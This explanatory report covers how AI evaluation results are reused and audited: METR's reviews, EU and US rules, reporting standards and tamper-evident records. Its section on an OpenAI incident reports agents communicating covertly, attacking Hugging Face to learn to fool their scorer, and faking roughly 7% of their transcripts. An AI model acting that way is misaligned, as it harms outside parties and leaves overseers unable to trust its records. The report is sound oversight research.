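METR's own tests are separate evidence that a regulator could count. But METR did not run them for this review, and it had already published its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. A regulator who had counted that publication should not count the result again when it reappears in the review.

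For the review, Anthropic gave METR a non-public document with the survey questions, some results from its internal monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR also used answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked during an earlier review. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for such work, although AI companies provide it with access and tokens.

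METR published an original review and an updated one, which omits the complaint about the missing answer because METR expected Anthropic to correct it. This was useful because an outsider found a mistake and the developer agreed to fix it. But anyone who reads only the corrected documents will think the first version was better than it was, and METR (2026) sensibly recommends the original review.

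### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym when some of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the non-profit METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system.

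The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a later visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They say the extra visits substantially deepened their understanding and led them to expand and revise the report. Readers of a report based only on the first two days could not have known what was missing.

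To test whether the larger collection was complete, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked in the collection for the agent that had sent each one. They concluded that its agents were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This was a good check that auditors could copy, though OpenAI had also supplied the messages. The investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts.

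However, the agents had tampered with some of the transcripts, and around 7% contained faked records of what an agent had done. The investigators noticed only fakes that were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The collection was far too large for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A model that doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct might both commit it and fail to report it. Another company's model would have been a better reader, although models from different companies also share many errors.

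The parties had agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI added. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the root causes, could take weeks or months.

OpenAI also wrote its own report on the incident, partly informed by the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication or check its claims. For these reasons, and because both documents draw on OpenAI's records, neither verifies the other.

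### A different answer about the threshold

Outsiders sometimes disagree with the developer. One of METR's criticisms in the spring was that Anthropic had considered only whether AI could fully automate research. AI might greatly speed up research while people still directed it, and that could be dangerous too. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had updated its threshold by August. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

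Anthropic then invited METR to investigate, and METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

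METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), though the true figure could easily be more or less than double.

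The 1.9 figure also describes the situation in October and includes models that finished training after Anthropic wrote its August report, so part of the disagreement may come from METR having later evidence. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further than the review. She thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but she was writing in November about the situation at that time.

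METR did its own analysis, but much of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR's estimate uses scores on Anthropic's version of a public index, so any flaw in how Anthropic built it would affect the estimate too. METR also asked staff how much AI helped them, and those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR had been sceptical of such self-reports when it reviewed the survey of 16 employees.

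Even so, METR's disagreement with Anthropic is more informative than agreement would have been. METR depends on Anthropic for access, which gives it a reason to avoid conflict, and shared data makes the same conclusion more likely. METR reached a different conclusion mostly by questioning the interpretation, which a rerun of Anthropic's benchmarks would not have tested.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

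McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis. That analysis will probably use much the same data. If so, a similar speed-up would not count as a second measurement.

A reader who knows only that METR reviewed a result knows little about how much its staff saw. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they used only Anthropic's internal report.

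| METR's work in 2026 | What the assessors saw | Time | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February report, on automated research | A non-public supplement, correspondence and answers from an earlier review | 6 March to 27 April | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Hugging Face investigation, with Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers | Six days on site | Could redact; removed some details of how the main model was trained |
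| Review of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Not stated | Could redact or veto; did neither |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Internal benchmark scores, other internal data and staff interviews | About 11 weeks | Could redact; removed most of the most informative evidence |

### OpenAI's advice and its critics

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators deals mostly with how to run a test and report it. Evaluators should state which claim they are testing and describe the tasks, the exact system, the harness and the budget. They should also explain how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, deliberate underperformance, broken tasks and questions the model had seen in training. If these checks led them to disqualify results, they should say which ones and why.

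This is good advice, and a report that followed it would also help readers work out what two evaluations have in common. OpenAI doesn't want everything kept confidential either, and it has shared its models' reasoning with METR and Apollo since GPT-5.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators of its models' capabilities run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding tool. This helps protect against underestimating a model because of a poor harness. But it could also make evaluations more alike. If several laboratories had time only for the baseline, a weakness in Codex would affect all their results.

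One of the critics' main complaints is that evaluators get too little time, and OpenAI's guidance sets no minimum. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

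Short deadlines probably make evaluations less independent as well as less thorough. Writing and checking new tasks takes time, so an evaluator with four days will tend to use existing tasks and software.

The critics also doubt that evaluators can be fully independent of the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that free access and computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a building with some of their staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, also has a business partnership to promote Anthropic's products.

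Some ties between outside reviewers and developers are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, suggests that universities, government agencies and civil society groups could also do evaluations. They would still need access to unreleased models and private records.

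METR's disagreement with Anthropic is evidence that an evaluator with such ties can still reach an unwelcome conclusion. But Anthropic invited the review and decided which parts of the evidence to redact. A company that expected criticism could choose not to invite anyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

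## What do current AI rules and standards say about reused results?

By late 2026, some laws and codes called for outside evaluations or audits, usually with exceptions, while others only required developers to disclose what testing they had done. An auditor who receives an old result needs to know whether new tests are required, who must run them, and whether earlier results can replace them. The rules deal mostly with who does the work. The EU's code of practice has the most detailed conditions for using earlier results.

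### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission says these are the few providers of the most advanced models. They can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet these duties, although following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security.

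Before putting a model on the EU market, a company that has signed the code must carry out a full assessment of its systemic risks. The assessment must cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. The company must test the model and have qualified independent evaluators test it too.

The code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model the company can use as a reference. The second applies if the company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint any. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code doesn't specify how much to allow.

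A company therefore can't meet the requirement by citing an outside evaluation of an older model, unless the new model qualifies for the first exception.

An independent external evaluator under the code has "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches conclusions free from the company's control. The company must give outside evaluators the information they need, including test sets and past results where appropriate. The definition of independence doesn't cover the test itself, so an outside laboratory could run Model A's 200 tasks with the developer's own harness and still count as independent.

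The code does require evaluations to be rigorous, but evaluators may choose how to show this. The code's examples include varying individual parts of a test and inspecting the model's outputs in detail, which could have exposed Model A's faulty grader.

Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, far more than SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

### When old results on the same model expire

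When a company repeats the full assessment of a model, it doesn't have to redo parts of the earlier one that are "still appropriate". The code sets no age limit for those parts. Instead, the company must update its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, such as from further training, new tools or more computing power when it answers;
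- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one;
- a finding that undermines the original tests, or a material improvement in testing methods.

The last of these covers a case missing from the Common Criteria's approach to changed software, because under the code an evaluation can go out of date even if the model has not changed.

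If the company makes a deliberate change that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model hasn't changed or a more capable one will take its place among them within a month.

These triggers depend heavily on the company noticing that something has changed. Boeing knew it had extended MCAS to low speeds but didn't think the change required a new safety assessment.

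### The conditions for a similarly safe model

To use the first exception, a company needs a "safe reference model" to compare with its new model. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so the new model might be exempt from outside biology tests but not from outside hacking tests.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It came onto the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the code's full assessment. In the second case, the company must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have its report.
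2. The company knows enough about how the model works and what it can do. The code assumes this for a company's own models. To use another company's model, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference:

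1. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model must score no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. There must be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk. This includes differences in behaviour, access to tools and safeguards.

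The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the exception as broad. In its easy example, a company trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it has a good case for treating Sonnet as similarly safe.

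Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would be a harder case. Anthropic had its own reasons for omitting some tests of Opus 5, so this example only illustrates how the conditions work. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology test with images, so it fails the second condition if read literally. Anthropic would have to argue that the increase was negligible or didn't matter.

The third condition would be harder to meet. The code compares single versions of models, so the reference would have to be either Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, or Fable 5, which has stricter biology safeguards than Opus 5. Opus 5 differs from either one in a known way that could increase the risk. Benchmark scores alone would not have shown this difference.

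### Are the conditions strict enough?

The rule about benchmark scores can be too strict or too lenient, depending on which increases count as minor. Suppose a company compares a new model with an equally capable one on nine benchmarks. If chance alone decides which model scores higher on each, and the results are independent, the chance that the new model scores higher on none of them is 1 in 512 (1/2⁹). Real benchmark scores are correlated, so the true chance would be greater, but a company will still often need the allowance for minor increases.

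The rule is too lenient if both models score near the maximum, because the benchmark then can't show that the new model is better. The code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should help, but cheap automated tests can quickly become too easy, as most of Anthropic's autonomy tests did for Opus 4.6.

Another weakness is that the reference model need not have had an outside evaluation. It may have come out before July 2025, or the company may have failed to find an evaluator. Medical devices that were on sale before 1976 had a similar role in the 510(k) system. The problem is smaller for AI because the field has advanced so quickly that a new model scoring no higher than one from early 2025 is now far behind the frontier.

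A chain of comparisons could be a bigger problem. Suppose an outside laboratory evaluates Model A, and the developer then exempts Model B from outside evaluation because it is similarly safe. Model B still goes through the rest of the assessment, and nothing in the conditions prevents the developer from using it as the reference for Model C. If each model scores two points higher than the last and the developer considers each increase minor, the fifth model after Model A will score ten points higher than Model A without any outside evaluation. A simple remedy would be to require developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

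The code does better than the 510(k) system when a reference model turns out to be unsafe. If the model loses its reference status, the company has six months to find another reference for the models that relied on it, or to do the work that the company skipped. But a developer can release several new models in six months.

### What the exemption removes

Similarly safe status exempts a company from outside testing before release and from some requirements after release. The code normally requires a company to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, but not for a risk that the status covers. If the status covers every systemic risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update its report on the model every six months.

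The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on a similarly safe model either. It must still justify the status to the AI Office, which can check the comparison, but a customer or outside auditor may never see it. The public could therefore know least about the models that rely most on another model's results.

None of these exemptions covers the company's own evaluations before release. Samwald and colleagues treat similarity as a reason for fewer outside checks, but still expect the new model to be tested. The exception is therefore closer to a generic drug's bioequivalence study than to a medical device's comparison on paper, although the company runs and judges the comparison itself.

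### American laws on disclosure and audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses third parties to do so. When it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply by reporting that none were involved.

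SB 53 doesn't specify whether an assessment must rest on new tests, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that presented Model A's 30% as Model B's score would therefore be taking a legal risk. That risk would probably be much lower if the developer disclosed that it was relying on Model A's result. The developer also describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require new disclosures.

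New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, but these don't necessarily involve new tests each year. Financial auditors also report annually, yet ISA 330 lets them leave some unchanged controls untested for two years. An AI auditor checking whether a company had followed its own safety policy might read last year's evaluation files and conclude that it had, without running the model.

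California enacted two more laws in September 2026, both about who carries out assessments. SB 813 sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models. In a press release on the California State Senate's website, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such AI safety law in the country. The framework operates under the state's Government Operations Agency and is voluntary, so developers can get a third-party assessment but don't have to.

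SB 813 changed a great deal in the legislature. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a version about a "California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is titled "Independent verification organizations". Readers should check which version a commentary on the law describes.

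Under Kalkar and colleagues' rule, a finding applies only to the version reviewed. If California's new organisations adopted this rule, a developer could still cite an old finding but could not present it as verification of an updated model.

The other law, AB 1405, covers the registration of AI auditors. It became law on the same day as SB 813, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analyses an early version, describes an enrolment process for auditors and minimum standards for audits under state laws. A register can help a customer identify an auditor and may make it easier to remove a dishonest one. But registration doesn't make it harder for an auditor to use a borrowed test, and it won't show that the auditor did so.

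### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessment, and an independent committee of the board.

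The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a commitment by each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

An assessor could meet this commitment without testing what a model can do. Suppose a company's procedure allows it to apply Model A's biology result to Model B if Model B scores lower on five automated tests. An auditor might confirm that the staff ran those tests, compared the scores correctly and followed the procedure, but Model A's original result could still be wrong. None of the four commitments mentions earlier results.

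The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will help decide what counts as a good assessment of their own work. Shared standards would make results easier to compare, but any weakness in them could affect all six companies.

In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) criticises the accord for not specifying who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and could gain from stricter requirements, but anyone can confirm the omission by reading the commitment. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report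 with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

One service that Desai describes does limit how long a result can last. The AICPA, an American accounting body, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) have combined an examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. Retesting this often should catch many changes in an agent soon after they happen. But if the tests stay the same, any fault in them will be repeated each quarter.

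### Standards for certifiers and evaluators

ISO/IEC 42006 covers organisations that certify AI management systems, the policies, roles and procedures a company uses to control its work on AI. The certificate applies to the company, not to any one model. A certifier might check that a developer has a process for evaluating models and keeps proper records, but it doesn't have to rerun an evaluation or decide whether a model is dangerous. An auditor who finds such a certificate attached to Model A's 30% score should treat it as evidence about the developer's organisation, and only as indirect evidence about the score.

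The certificate may itself rely on earlier work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, lets a certifier take account of another certifier's audits if it keeps enough evidence to justify doing so. ISO/IEC 17065 has a comparable rule for product tests.

NIST AI 800-2, the draft US guidance on benchmark evaluations, is voluntary and explains how to plan and run an automated evaluation. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on NIST AI 800-2 and is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. Using an existing test is therefore the normal case under this guidance, which doesn't explain how to build a new one.

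The Network's guidance also does not cover the interpretation of results, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. Developers most often omit the human studies and expert attacks when they carry results over, so the guidance leaves out tests for which evaluators may need it most.

The Network treats earlier scores as a point of comparison. It suggests that evaluators choosing a benchmark consider whether others have already reported results on it, because those results can help with validation and give context. This advice is practical for an evaluator with little money, but it also encourages evaluators to use the same few tests.

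Even a careful outside test may be less precise than the original. If evaluators need to tune their prompts, the Network suggests as a rule of thumb that they use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and report results on the rest. That would leave 40 to 60 of Model A's 200 tasks for the reported score. At a true success rate of 30%, a score based on 60 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, compared with about 6 for all 200. If a laboratory got 40% on its 60 tasks, that would not show that the developer's 30% was wrong, and a result of 30% would support the developer's figure only loosely.

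The Network asks evaluators to label each version of a test, keep full logs of both the model and any AI grader, and mark whether each run was for debugging or for the final result. An auditor could learn much more about an old score from those records than from the score alone.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The AI Evaluator Forum responded with *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for making such work credible. Its more than 100 signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

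The letter is stricter than the accord about independence. Its signatories say AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. Accenture's partnership to promote Anthropic's products seems hard to reconcile with the condition on other business. The signatories also want protection from retaliation, and prompt publication of findings and evidence with only limited, temporary redactions.

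Embedded evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including to its data and tools. This would have helped the investigators at OpenAI, who had to request records instead of searching for them. But it would also make it easy for evaluators to run the company's tests in its harness, and so repeat any faults in them.

The letter's condition most relevant to shared errors is that companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. If one organisation inspected Model A's grader while another wrote new tasks, they could catch different mistakes. But the letter doesn't require the organisations to use different tests, and it doesn't discuss earlier results.

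The AI Evaluator Forum cites its own AEF-1 standard as an example of how to write down terms for credible evaluations. The evaluation groups METR, SecureBio and Transluce are among its early adopters. The standard, like the letter, is voluntary, and the signatories acknowledge that far more work is needed.

### What an auditor still has to find out

If an auditor receives Model A's 30% result with a statement that the developer followed one of these rules in obtaining it, the auditor could use the statement to answer some questions about the result but not others.

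| Rule or standard | What it requires | Who does the work | What the auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Tests before release, without repeating earlier work that is still appropriate | The provider and independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Whether outsiders tested this model, or only a reference model, or neither |
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of risk assessments and third-party involvement | The developer | Which model and tests the results came from |
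| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure of safety frameworks and incidents | The developer | Whether anybody outside the company tested the model |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | An auditor | Whether the audit included new tests |
| California's SB 813 (voluntary) | No assessment unless a developer seeks one | An independent verification organisation | Which version it assessed, and whether it ran its own tests |
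| California's AB 1405 | Registration of auditors | The auditors who register | What evidence the registered auditor used |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside assessment of whether controls work | An external auditor or evaluator, with independence undefined | Whether the assessor tested the model or only the controls |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Requirements for certifying a company's AI management system | A certification body | Whether the model's evaluation was sound |
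| NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guidance (voluntary) | Good practice in running automated tests | Any evaluator; the Network's version is for third parties | Whether the borrowed test was sound, and what its score means for safety |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter (voluntary) | Independence, access and openness for embedded evaluators | Several outside organisations | Whether they shared tasks, tools or graders with the company |

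## How can an auditor tell where a result came from?

An auditor has to trace a result back to the test that produced it. That depends on the result's provenance, the record of who produced it, which model was tested, which test and settings were used, and which earlier work it came from. This record may be missing, false, or accurate for only part of the test.

### What should the record contain?

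An auditor needs at least the following:

- the exact version of the model, and which safeguards were on
- the version of the test, and which of its items the evaluator used
- the harness and its version
- the elicitation, including prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts
- the grader, with its instructions
- the dates of the run and of any later rescoring
- who ran the test, and who paid for it
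- the raw records
- any attempts, tasks or whole runs that the evaluator left out, with reasons
- every earlier result or test that the evaluator drew on

A single missing field can make a score hard to interpret. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B on the same general-knowledge test, a difference that came from the harness.

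The last item matters most for reuse. If every report listed its sources, a reader would know when two safety scores shared questions because both used HarmBench. The list should also include tests that the evaluator adapted. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark, into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but its scores aren't comparable with scores on the original.

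### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests in system cards. A reader can give a card one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. The score covers only reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

Evaluation Cards, the system for tracing published scores, covers AI benchmarks of all kinds. According to EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on*, the project runs no evaluations itself. It takes scores from Every Eval Ever, a shared database with a standard format for results. (A separate reporting proposal, *EvalCards* (2025), has almost the same name.)

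| Field | STREAM's checklist | Every Eval Ever's format |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version | Model identifier, and the service or software that ran it if known |
| Safeguards | Those active during the test | No separate field |
| Test version and items | Number and type of items | Source of the data, with item identifiers if available |
| Harness | No separate item | Name and version, though "unknown" is allowed |
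| Elicitation | Techniques used, in enough detail | Settings such as output length, if available |
| Grader | Who or what graded, how, and how well graders agreed | Grading model and its instructions, if available |
| Dates | Time allowed for interpreting results before release | Date of the record; date of the run is optional |
| Who ran it and who paid | No separate item | Reporting organisation and its relationship to the developer, but not who paid |
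| Raw records | One sample item and answer | Optional file of individual results |
| Exclusions | How the evaluator chose a subset of items | No separate field |
| Earlier results and tests | No separate item | Whether the score came from a document or directly from a run |

STREAM is stronger on safeguards and grading, while Every Eval Ever is stronger on the harness and who ran the test. Neither has a field for who paid for the test or requires a full list of earlier results and tests.

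STREAM has one rule that would help with carried-over results. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information that appears only in another document. A developer that relied on Model A's test in Model B's system card would therefore have to repeat the test's details in Model B's card instead of referring readers to Model A's.

Neither scheme marks reuse, but Every Eval Ever comes closest because it records whether a score entered the database from a document or a run. This doesn't show whether the document was the first to report the score. A developer's original paper and a leaderboard that copied the paper's figure would both count as documents.

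Copied scores could look like agreement between evaluators under the definitions in the EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed*. A score counts as "multi-party" if the database has more than one record for the same model, benchmark and metric. A separate check flags records that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range. If an index republishes a developer's score, the two records match, so the check doesn't flag them. An auditor would have to follow the site's links to the sources to see that one score was copied from the other.

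### Do only 3% of scores have complete documentation?

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* reports that "only ~3%" of scores have complete setup documentation. The figure comes from June 2026, when Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They found at least one required setting missing from 48,698 of them, leaving 1,763 (3.5%) with every required setting documented.

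For most tests, a result counted as "complete" if it recorded only two settings: the maximum length of the model's output and its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Tests of agents also had to record the harness, the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. None of the agent results recorded the plan or the limits. A result could count as complete without any record of the model's safeguards, the grader or who paid for the test.

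The figure was also too strict in some cases. Some tests score a model directly from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, so a missing temperature setting makes no difference. An evaluator may also have published a setting that somebody left out when copying the score to a leaderboard.

Developers' reports had the largest gaps. Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

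The figure has since changed. On a later version of the site's front page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of results leave at least one setup item undisclosed, so about 22% are complete. This sixfold rise in a few months doesn't show that reporting improved, because the database had grown and the Coalition had replaced the old definition with eight items, each counted only where relevant. Anyone who quotes either percentage should give its date and definition.

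A laboratory can rerun a test whose temperature wasn't disclosed by choosing its own, but if its score differs from the original, it won't know whether the temperature was the reason. The Coalition's claim that results with an undisclosed item can't be independently rerun is therefore too strong.

None of these figures covers tests that developers kept to themselves. The database contains only reported results, as EvalEval Coalition acknowledges.

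### Signatures, logs and attested hardware

A complete record can still be false. Three techniques make it harder to falsify one, and each builds on the one before.

To create a signed record of its tests on Model A, the developer starts with a file containing the results of 200 attempts. It puts the file through a public formula that produces a digest, a short string of characters that changes if even one character in the file changes. The developer then signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

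If an outsider changes 50 passes to failures, the digest no longer matches. But the signature doesn't stop the developer from changing the file, signing the new version and deleting the old one.

The developer also adds each digest to an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not change or remove them. The log combines all its entries into a single digest, called a root, and outside organisations keep copies of each root. An auditor asks for one proof that Model A's record is in the log and another that each later root extends the earlier ones.

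If the developer rewrites an old record, these proofs fail. If it shows one log to the auditor and another to a regulator, the roots won't match the witnesses' copies. Web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose improperly issued website certificates. But a developer can still invent the results before logging them.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The processor calculates a digest of the program and its settings, puts it in a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report also identifies the program's own key, which the program uses to sign its results.

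The auditor compares the digest in the report with the digest of code that somebody has already inspected. If they match, and the keys and signatures are valid, the results came from that code and the developer didn't just type in a score. However, the digest has to cover the model's weights, the tasks and the grader as well as the harness, or the developer could substitute a different model.

| What goes wrong | Signed record | Signed record in a witnessed log | Signed and logged record from attested hardware |
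|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider alters the file | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| The developer replaces the file later | Not exposed, unless somebody kept the original | Exposed | Exposed |
| The developer invents the results before signing | Not exposed | Not exposed | Exposed |
| An attacker breaks the hardware or steals the manufacturer's key | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not exposed |
| The grader rejects correct answers | Not exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |

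Ghanem and Al-Bander use these techniques to build a scale of evidence, and others could use the scale to decide how much credit to give a result. The scale measures who could have tampered with a record, so it doesn't help with honest mistakes. With all three techniques in place, Model A's faulty grader would still have produced 30%, and the auditor would have had strong evidence that the figure came from the grader.

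Signatures and witnessed logs are established technology, but AI developers don't routinely use them when publishing evaluations. Researchers have designed ways to run benchmark audits inside attested hardware. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose extending this protection to every action an AI agent takes with its tools. They estimate how many faults such an audit would catch by calculating from assumed figures, not by measuring working systems.

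### Authentic but incomplete records

A record can be genuine and still leave out part of the test. Suppose Model A passed 24 of the first 120 tasks and 36 of the last 80, which were easier for it. If the harness stopped saving results after task 120, the file would show a success rate of 20% instead of 30%. The developer could still sign and log that file, and attested hardware could confirm that nobody had altered it.

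Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a case from a company that provides verification technology. Its software recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses but stopped reading each one after 8,388,608 bytes. The company had to exclude 82 addresses because the software might have read only part of them. For 74 of these, the recording was exactly as long as the limit. A digest of such a recording would be correct but would not cover the rest of the page.

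Their remedy is to attach three facts to every important record: whether the recording finished, which population it came from, and what the evaluator excluded and why. An auditor without these facts should draw conclusions only about the part the record covers. For Model A, the statement "120 of 200 tasks recorded" would have revealed the problem.

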